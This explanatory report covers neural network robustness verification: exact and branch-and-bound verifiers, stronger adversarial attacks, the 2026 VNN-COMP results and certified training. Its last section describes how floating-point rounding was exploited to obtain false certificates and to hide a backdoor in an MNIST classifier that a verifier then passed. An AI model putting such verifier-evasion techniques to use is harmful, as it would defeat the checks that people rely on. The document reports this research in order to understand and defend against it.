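The solver begins by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation from the example with two ReLUs. In that example, the second ReLU has bounds l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and z = −0.5 at x = 0. With b = 0.5, the constraints allow an output of 0.25, the same spurious value as before. With b = 0 the output must be 0, and with b = 1 no output satisfies the constraints. Fixing b at 0 or 1 therefore removes the spurious value, so the solver applies branch and bound to the binary variables.

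A ReLU needs a binary variable only if its input can be either negative or positive. Good bounds on the inputs show that most ReLUs can't change state when the image changes by at most ε. Tjeng and colleagues calculate these bounds by interval arithmetic first and use slower linear programming only for ReLUs whose state intervals can't determine. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 could change state, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced the separate lower and upper bounds with a single symmetric limit, as some earlier verifiers did, the average time rose to 77 minutes.

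### Images that passed the attack and failed the exact check

Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and their solver on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The table gives the adversarial error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong either unchanged or after some change of up to ε. A range means the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. "Certified" refers to training methods that minimise a proven bound on the worst-case loss.

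| Images and ε | Network | Training | Error found by PGD | True error | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional, 48,064 ReLUs | Certified | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 46 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Adversarial | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 136 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Two layers of 200 ReLUs | Adversarial | 9.03% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
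| MNIST, 0.1 | One layer of 500 ReLUs | Certified | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 9.54% | 10.68% | 7.3 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Convolutional, 48,064 ReLUs | Certified | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 99 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 22.70% | 25.79% | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |
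| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Convolutional, 6,244 ReLUs | Certified | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual, 107,496 ReLUs | Certified | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15 s |

The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had found one, and for others on which PGD had failed. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs and certified training, it found 27 such additional images at ε = 0.1 and 976 at ε = 0.4. About one in six of the images that survived PGD at ε = 0.4 was vulnerable.

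Verification time depends less on the size of the network than on how many ReLUs can change state. The largest network took 15 seconds per image, while the one with a single layer of 500 ReLUs took over five minutes and still left about a sixth of the images undecided.

Most of the images PGD missed had their nearest adversarial example almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that the basins are smaller for these images. They warn that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many of its adversarial examples as possible just within ε, so that it appears robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

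### Branch and bound as an attack

PGD misses adversarial examples because it gets stuck, whereas the solver misses them because it runs out of time. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches in a program called BaB-Attack. It searches over which ReLUs are on or off, rather than over pixels, because fixing these states makes the network linear.

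A verifier has to discard every case, so it usually splits the one with the worst bound and builds a wide, shallow tree. An attack needs only one bad image, so BaB-Attack goes deep:

1. Run cheap attacks and keep the near misses, images that almost change the label.
2. Split on eight ReLUs at once, which gives 256 cases, and compute a lower bound on the margin for each. Discard cases with a positive bound, choose among the others at random with a preference for the most negative, and split those again.
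3. Fix further ReLUs to the state that the near misses have in common, and give the much smaller problem that remains to a mixed-integer solver.
4. At the same time, search around individual near misses. Keep the ReLUs on which the near misses agree as they are, free the others, and let the solver find the best combination.

Zhang and colleagues ran three standard attacks, two of them versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the images that none of them broke. The "undecided" column counts the images that neither the attacks nor the verifier settled, and the last two columns show how many of these a mixed-integer solver and BaB-Attack broke within an hour each.

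| Network and ε | Broken by standard attacks | Proven robust | Undecided | Broken by solver | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B, 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C, 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D, 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E, 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F, 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

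BaB-Attack broke 88 images in total, compared with 56 for the solver. On network B, its successes took under three minutes on average, while the solver's took 37 minutes. The best of six further attacks on pixels, a random search called Square, broke seven of the same undecided images.

On network B, the guided splitting alone found adversarial examples for 6 images, and adding the search around the gradient attacks' near misses raised this to 31. So the gradient attacks had often come close to an adversarial example without finding one. The team later built BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN, according to Zhang's conference slides.

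The standard attacks broke 13,430 images on the six networks. They caught 99.3% of the vulnerable images if the 88 found later are the only others. But 3,112 images are undecided, and if all of those are vulnerable too, the attacks caught only 81%.

### Tightening both bounds at once

BaB-Attack improves only the upper bound on the smallest margin. The verifier in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) improves both the upper and lower bounds, and stops when either bound settles the question or when the gap between them falls below a tolerance the user chooses.

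For the upper bound, E-Globe replaces the binary variable with two non-negative numbers p and q. The ReLU's input is p − q, its output is p, and the product pq must be 0. An input of −0.5, for example, requires p = 0 and q = 0.5. This still describes the ReLU exactly, but an ordinary nonlinear optimiser can handle it. The optimiser may stop at a local optimum, as PGD may, but any solution is a real run of the network (up to a small numerical tolerance) and therefore gives a valid upper bound. E-Globe gets lower bounds from a linear relaxation with branch and bound, and uses the ReLU states in the best solution so far to decide where to split next.

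On 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, the upper bounds were on average 0.0005 above the true minimum margin for ε = 0.01 and 0.003 above it for ε = 0.03, compared with 0.17 and 0.20 for PGD. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, which took only about 0.002 seconds. Li, Kazi and colleagues also count PGD as producing no bound when it finds no counterexample, although the margin at any image it tries is a valid upper bound.

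On ten MNIST images and a network with two layers of 50 ReLUs, E-Globe's upper bound was 0.0004 above the true minimum at ε = 0.01 and 0.43 above it, or about 4%, at ε = 0.1. A fast certified lower bound, from the relaxation α-CROWN, was 35.5 below the true minimum at ε = 0.1. In one difficult CIFAR-10 case, the upper bound was close to the true minimum almost from the start, and the hundreds of rounds of splitting that followed mainly raised the lower bound.

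The published pseudocode contains an error. After a split, it sets the overall lower bound to the largest of the bounds it has, but it should use the smallest among the cases that remain. In the example with two ReLUs, where the two cases had lower bounds of 0 and 0.5, following the pseudocode literally would give a lower bound of 0.5 for a network whose minimum is 0.

### When an attack is close enough

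*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) contains the largest comparison between attacks and exact answers. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept the closest adversarial example that any attack found for each image, and computed the true minimum distance with Tjeng and colleagues' solver. The attacks overestimated the minimum by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. The error was also predictable, since a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained over 99% of the variation in the true ones. A faster version of the same attacks did about as well and took eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full study needed about 45,000 core-hours.

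An error of 2% to 4% is usually small enough for comparing two training methods or estimating a classifier's average robustness, and it is much smaller than the error of many certified bounds. On small MNIST networks that had not been trained for verification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified lower bound was less than half the true minimum distance.

A verdict on a single image is riskier. If an attack overestimates the distance by the average 4% and the limit is 0.1, it wrongly passes an image only when the true minimum lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. A tester could correct for an error of that size by attacking with a slightly larger limit, but Carlini and colleagues saw individual errors ten times as large, though with a single attack instead of seven.

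More computation can remove the error on some networks. Zhang and colleagues also studied the CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs on which PGD had missed at least 161 vulnerable images in Tjeng and colleagues' test. This time the standard attacks broke 1,071 images, and the verifier proved every other correctly classified image robust, so the attacks had missed no vulnerable images. On the residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, one image remained undecided. Both networks had undergone certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove.

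We have less reason to trust an attack on networks without such training. On network F, which had ordinary training, 1,181 images remained undecided even after BaB-Attack. Marro and Lombardi's averages leave out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver did not find the exact minimum, and their networks had at most about 80,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether attacks come as close to the minimum on images and networks that are too hard to solve exactly.

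## The annual verifier competition: branch and bound at its current limits

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers on a common set of problems every year since 2020. Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit. α,β-CROWN, a tool from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, won again in July 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Wyllie (2024) reported the team's fourth win in a row in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and the team has won both competitions since.

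### Rules and scores

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, most with a running time of six hours or less. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

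A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing gains points only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

Nobody knows the correct answer to most instances in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In earlier years they allowed for rounding by accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted set. One tool could then correctly prove a property that another had "refuted" with an input just outside the set. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly inside the set. If the output falls short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the counterexample still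 earns its points but does not count against tools that proved the property. The organisers do not ask for proofs, so a false claim that a property holds is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The table shows the main-track results for seven of the 13 tools. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
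| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, or shared it, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. The runner-up is remarkable because an AI wrote it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it overtook tools that research groups had been developing for years. In 2025, under the same scoring, Kaulen and colleagues had ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

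### A quick attack, then linear bounds

α,β-CROWN goes through a series of increasingly expensive steps and stops as soon as one of them settles the instance. It begins with a gradient attack such as PGD. If the attack fails, the tool computes a lower bound on the safety margin.

Only undecided neurons, whose input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, need a relaxation. The tool encloses each one between the two lines from the opening section, the lower of which has an adjustable slope α:

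$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The upper line is furthest from the actual function at z = 0, where the difference is −ul/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 3, the difference is 0.75. Neurons whose range extends far to both sides of zero therefore loosen the bound the most.

The tool then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
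2. Replace each undecided ReLU's output by one of its two lines. Where the weight is positive, a small output is the bad case, so use the lower line. Where it is negative, use the upper line.
3. Each neuron's input is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute that sum and repeat step 2, until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function w·x + b that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum is easy to find. If every pixel may move by up to ε from its value in the original image x₀, the worst case moves each pixel in whichever direction lowers the sum, and the bound is

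$$w\cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

To draw the lines, the tool needs l and u for every undecided neuron, so it first runs the same procedure on each hidden layer in turn, starting from the input. This is all matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

The tool then tunes the slopes. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust thousands of slopes at once and stop at any time without risking a false proof. It does this by gradient ascent, which attacks also use to adjust pixels. It tunes the bounds on the hidden layers together with the final bound.

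SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, shows what these steps can achieve on their own. It runs PGD, computes linear bounds, tunes the slopes and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. On a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, it found all 662 known counterexamples and 161 of the 418 proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain some of the shortfall, but most of the techniques in a leading verifier are there to produce proofs.

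Attacks do less well when counterexamples are deliberately hidden. On a benchmark of networks trained to hide them from gradient attacks, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Splitting on undecided neurons

If the bound is still negative, α,β-CROWN starts splitting the problem into cases according to whether each undecided neuron is on or off. With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. For k = 30, that is about 1.07 billion, and checking them all at one millisecond each would take about 12 days.

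Branch and bound usually avoids this:

1. Keep a list of open cases, each with the on/off decisions made so far and a lower bound on the margin. At the start there is one case with no decisions.
2. Take the open cases with the worst bounds. On a graphics processor, the tool can handle a large batch of them at once.
3. In each, choose an undecided neuron and create two new cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
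4. Compute a lower bound for each new case, and discard the case if the bound is positive.
5. If the list is empty, the property holds. If some input turns out to have a negative margin, the property is false. Otherwise return to step 2 until time runs out.

When the tool discards a case after five decisions, it avoids checking the roughly 34 million combinations of the other 25 neurons. This is how Tjeng and colleagues' solver could finish in seconds even with over a hundred undecided ReLUs on average.

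When the verifier fixes a neuron as on, the neuron's output equals its input z, so it no longer needs a relaxation. This case also requires z to be at least 0, but z depends on all the pixels, so the verifier can't express that constraint by narrowing the range of any one of them. Instead, the tool subtracts βz from its linear function, where β is the multiplier in the tool's name and is at least 0. The bound stays valid because z is at least 0 for every input in the case, so the subtraction never raises the function there. A positive β raises the function where z is negative, which keeps inputs outside the case from setting the minimum. Gradient ascent tunes β along with the slopes.

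The two-ReLU network from the opening section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), is a small example. If the first ReLU is on, the linear bound is y ≥ 0.75x − 0.25. Over the full range from −1 to 1, the minimum of this bound is −1, at x = −1, where the first ReLU is off. Subtracting βx with β = 0.75 leaves only the constant, which raises the lower bound from −1 to −0.25.

However, the relaxation already gave −0.25 before any split, and the case with the first ReLU off also gives −0.25. Splitting on the first ReLU therefore did not improve the bound, whereas splitting on the second proved that y never falls below 0. In a large network, a poor choice of split near the top of the tree makes the verifier repeat the same wasted work in every case below it.

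α,β-CROWN normally shortlists neurons by a quick score, tries a split on each and keeps the best. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try two successive splits instead of one, but only near the top of the tree because the trials are slow. One of their scoring rules counts how many further neurons a split settles, a in one case and b in the other, and computes ab/(a + b + 1). A split that settles 9 and 1 scores 0.8, while one that settles 5 and 5 scores 2.3. The formula favours balance because a lopsided split leaves one case almost as hard as the original.

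Trial splits can also spare the verifier later splits. If a neuron is on in both trial cases, it is on everywhere, and the verifier never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues use such facts in Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, but not in α,β-CROWN, whose automatic choice of slopes can loosen a bound after a neuron's range has narrowed. Across the two tools, lookahead solved up to 57% more instances than existing ways of choosing which neuron to split.

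### A limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Without a split, no choice of slopes can improve on −0.25 in the example, because the triangle around each ReLU is already the tightest convex shape that contains its graph. Salman and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limits all verifiers that relax each neuron separately. They used more than 22 years of processor time to find the best bounds that any such method could give, but these bounds closed little of the gap between the existing bounds and the worst cases that attacks had found.

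Splitting gets past the limit, and so do constraints that involve several neurons at once. In the example, the second ReLU's output can never exceed the first's, because its input is always 0.5 smaller. Each triangle constrains only one neuron, so the triangles allow points that break this rule. Adding the rule as a constraint raises the lower bound on y from −0.25 to 0 without a split.

Such a constraint is a cutting plane, since it cuts away part of the relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. α,β-CROWN can derive cutting planes from cases it has already discarded. Suppose it has proven that no counterexample has neurons 4 and 9 on and neuron 17 off. With b = 1 for on and b = 0 for off, every remaining counterexample must satisfy

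$$b_4 + b_9 + (1-b_{17}) \le 2$$

The tool can use this inequality in all the other open cases, so work on one branch of the tree helps elsewhere.

In 2025 the team added another pruning method, Clip-and-Verify. Recalculating every neuron's range after each split would be slow, so verifiers often keep the old ranges even though the case is now smaller. Clip-and-Verify uses the linear constraints to cut away parts of the input set that cannot contain a counterexample, and tightens the neurons' ranges to match. This makes the useless split in the example useful. If the first ReLU is on, x is at least 0, so the second ReLU's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of between −1.5 and 0.5. The upper line becomes 0.5x, and y is at least x − 0.5x, which is never negative. If the first ReLU is off, the second must be off too, and y is 0. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the team says the method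 more than halved both problem size and running time in verifying the stability of neural network controllers.

### Where the winner ran out of time

α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 instances in 2026. Of these, 77 involved vision transformers, and all but two of the rest involved other networks that handle images. The table gives its results on eight benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved |
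|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
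| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

As in Tjeng and colleagues' tests, the size of a network is a poor guide to difficulty. Even a network with 67 million parameters is manageable if it has only two inputs, because a verifier can divide the input square into small pieces without having to choose which neurons to split. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but some of them allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons decided. In another benchmark, verifiers must determine whether a controller keeps a small drone stable throughout a region of its possible states. That network has 275 parameters and six inputs, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties.

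The type of layer matters a great deal. Transformers, the design behind current language models, multiply variables together and pass them through exponential functions, and straight lines enclose these operations less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The benchmark's designers made the task easier by using transformers with only two or three layers, three attention heads each, and simpler normalisation than usual. These models classify only about 60% of unchanged images correctly, and no pixel may change by more than 1/255. α,β-CROWN still left 38% of the instances undecided. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, and nobody refuted any of them, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

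Proving properties of the traffic-sign networks is even harder. Their neurons output only −1 or 1, and linear bounds cannot closely approximate a jump between two values. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

Even the way someone writes a network down can affect the result. The ReluSplitter benchmark takes a network and rewrites it so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided neurons. To see how this is possible, take a neuron that is always on and simply passes on its input z. For any number t,

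$$z = t + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-z)$$

If z can be either above or below t, the right-hand side has two undecided ReLUs where there were none before. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in this benchmark, but PyRAT solved only 78%.

Some newer problems involve relational properties, which compare several runs. Such a property might require that raising an input never lowers the output, or that two networks behave alike. A verifier that bounds each run separately does not account for the inputs the runs share, just as interval arithmetic did not account for both ReLUs in the example receiving the same x. The 2026 competition introduced a file format that can express relational properties, along with two sets of 50 such problems for the aircraft networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 100, with 46 proofs and 54 counterexamples. The 46 proofs all came from one set, on which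 PyRAT proved 40 properties and Vibecheck 34. The other set tested monotonicity, and every property in it was false.

These percentages do not carry over to ordinary images because the benchmarks leave out easy cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic linear bound could already prove robust, and the transformer benchmark also excludes those that PGD could break.

### Changing a few pixels by any amount

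Most of the image benchmarks allow a small change to every pixel. An attacker might instead change a handful of pixels completely, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. A verifier then also has to account for every possible choice of pixels, and there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) begins with the same backward pass, which yields a linear function of the pixels. Each pixel can lower that function by a limited amount. Subtracting the five largest of these amounts gives the worst case for five changed pixels, so one sort replaces checking trillions of combinations. The resulting bound is valid but often too loose, because the relaxation has to allow for every combination at once.

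FocusBranch therefore splits on which pixels change. One kind of split creates a case for each pixel, in which that pixel changes and at most four others may. If the pixel has little influence, the attacker has used one of the five changes to little effect, and the bound improves. Because 784 pixels produce many cases, a second kind of split uses larger groups. Each case might require at least two of the changed pixels to lie within a certain group of 50, with the groups chosen so that every possible pair falls inside at least one, and a single proof then covers many pairs. Before it starts, the program tests samples of both kinds of case, estimates how long each plan would take, and picks the fastest. It sends any case it can neither prove nor split further to a mixed-integer solver.

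Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, nearly all on 28 × 28 images of digits or clothing, and left out images for which they already knew a counterexample. The time limit was 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network.

| Pixels changed | Ways to choose them in a 28 × 28 image | Images proven robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 952 of 954 (99.8%) |
| 4 | 16 billion | 839 of 849 (98.8%) |
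| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 641 of 740 (86.6%) |
| 6 | 316 trillion | 367 of 646 (56.8%) |

The best earlier program proved 375 of the 740 images for five pixels, so this is a large improvement, but it extends the proofs by roughly one pixel. Larger networks also take longer to verify. For three pixels, proofs averaged 7.5 seconds on a network with 3,604 neurons and 13 minutes on one with 34,688.

### Training networks to be provable

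Certified training, which many of the classifiers in the previous section had undergone, makes networks easier to verify. During training, developers minimise a proven bound on the loss, usually computed with interval arithmetic because it is fast enough to run millions of times. A network can do well by this measure only if this crude method gives tight bounds for it, which means that most of its neurons stay on or stay off when the image changes slightly.

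That restriction costs accuracy. The method behind the strongest classifiers in the 2026 competition, MTL-IBP, softens it by mixing the interval loss with the loss that an attack finds:

$$L = (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

Setting κ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and with κ = 1 training optimises only the interval bound. A small κ produces a more accurate network but leaves more work for branch and bound.

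Ladner and colleagues give results for six such classifiers, which they describe as state of the art. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and provably still would after any allowed change. The last column also counts the undecided images, so it gives an upper bound on the true share.

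| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
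| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on 1,433 of its images, enough to reverse the order. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks took almost 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification is becoming a bottleneck, because better training is of limited use if proving the result takes too much computing time.

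At ε = 8/255, the tradeoff for proof is lower accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger network without regard to provability. It classified about 94% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly and about 74% after a standard set of attacks at this ε. The best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, less than half of the larger network's accuracy under attack.

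Nearly all of this difference of 38 percentage points comes from the training. The verifier leaves only 1.34% of the certified network's images undecided, so even a perfect verifier could not raise the network's figure above 36.83%. The training produces a network that misclassifies 43% of unchanged images, an error rate few users would accept in exchange for a guarantee about changes too small to see.

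A better attack could lower the 74% figure, and the network it describes is far too large for a complete verifier to check. The 35.49% figure could fall only if the verifier contained an error.

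## Verifiers that certified something false

When researchers prove that a verification method is sound, they assume exact arithmetic, but the program that implements the method rounds numbers and can have bugs. In 2020 and 2021, two research groups deliberately exploited rounding to obtain false certificates. Later tests found ordinary programming mistakes in several leading tools.

### Rounding and the order of addition

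Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits of each number. Near 100 million, the numbers that this format can store are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing, and the result of a sum depends on its order:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$
$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers, so their rounding errors are usually tiny. But a neuron may add hundreds of products, and each software library adds them in an order chosen to suit the hardware. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores on two machines.

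A proof over the real numbers shows that the exact safety margin is positive. If that margin is smaller than the rounding error, the running network can still give the wrong label. The verifier rounds too, so even the margin it calculates may be wrong.

### Certified images with adversarial examples

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the program that Tjeng and colleagues built on their mixed-integer encoding. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and picked 32 images for each that MIPVerify had certified as robust. They then treated each image as follows:

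1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just certify it. The aim is to find this brightness to within a ten-millionth.
2. Use the verifier to find the image with the smallest margin among all those within ε of the darkened one.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that image and keep the ones that lower the margin, until the label changes.

Jia and Rinard made 320 attempts at this, using five implementations of the networks' convolutional layers from the software library PyTorch. In 82 attempts, they found an adversarial example where MIPVerify had certified that none existed. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the other four, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases the third step was unnecessary because the network, when run, already mislabeled the image from the second step.

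In all of these failures, the attackers had tuned the image to the edge of what the verifier would certify. The failures do not show that any of the original 64 certificates was false, and errors of this size would not matter for an image with a comfortable margin. Looser methods have some protection because their pessimistic bounds require a larger margin. For example, CROWN, a fast verifier that uses only linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

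That protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one in which a neuron's input has a maximum of exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic the neuron never turns on. They fixed the competing score at 0.0000001. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors pushed the neuron's output above the competing score in all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by ten million at the end would make them look normal.

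### A backdoor that the verifier missed

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues produced a much larger error in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). Their network has a single input between 0 and 1. For part of that range, its key neuron computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion. Adding 1 to a number that large has no effect, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

The running network adds the 1 last, so the neuron outputs 1 and the label changes. The solver inside MIPVerify may add in a different order, and if it adds the 1 earlier, it gets 0. MIPVerify then reports that every input has the same label. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

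A weight of 18 quadrillion would be easy to notice, so the team spread it over 50 layers, which brings the typical weight down to between 2 and 3. This version still fooled all three solvers in more than 90% of cases with the smallest ω, and in every case with larger values.

They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. The trigger is a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, which never occurs in the MNIST images. Any ε above 0.05 allows that change, so a correct verifier would find the backdoor. But the altered classifier passes verification exactly as the original does, even though brightening the pixel can make it behave as the attacker chose. This would matter most if an authority certified networks submitted by outside companies, because each company would control both its network and how it runs.

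### Possible repairs

Zombori and colleagues suggest making very small changes to the weights before verification. This defeats their attack, which depends on two huge products cancelling exactly, but they expect other numerical attacks are possible.

One might also certify a slightly larger ε than necessary. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee, since an attacker who designs the network can make the rounding error as large as they like. They discuss three more thorough repairs:

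- **Exact arithmetic.** The solver could calculate with fractions instead of rounded numbers. This would probably be too slow, and the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.
- **Directed rounding.** The verifier could always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and add an allowance for the running network's own errors. The certificate then holds only for particular software and hardware.
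- **Coarser numbers.** Developers could restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result.

The last repair removes the mismatch completely, but it can make the proof harder. Every tool in the 2026 competition failed on the binarised traffic-sign classifiers, which are close to the extreme case.

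PyRAT's developers claim that the tool accounts for rounding errors, but in 2026 they limited that claim to CPUs, although they entered the competition on a machine with a GPU.

### Errors in the competitions

The annual competition counts how often each tool gives an incorrect result or fails to supply a valid counterexample. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting any counterexample that came within 0.000001 of a violation. The table gives both 2025 counts, from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 count, from Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool did not take part.

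| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |

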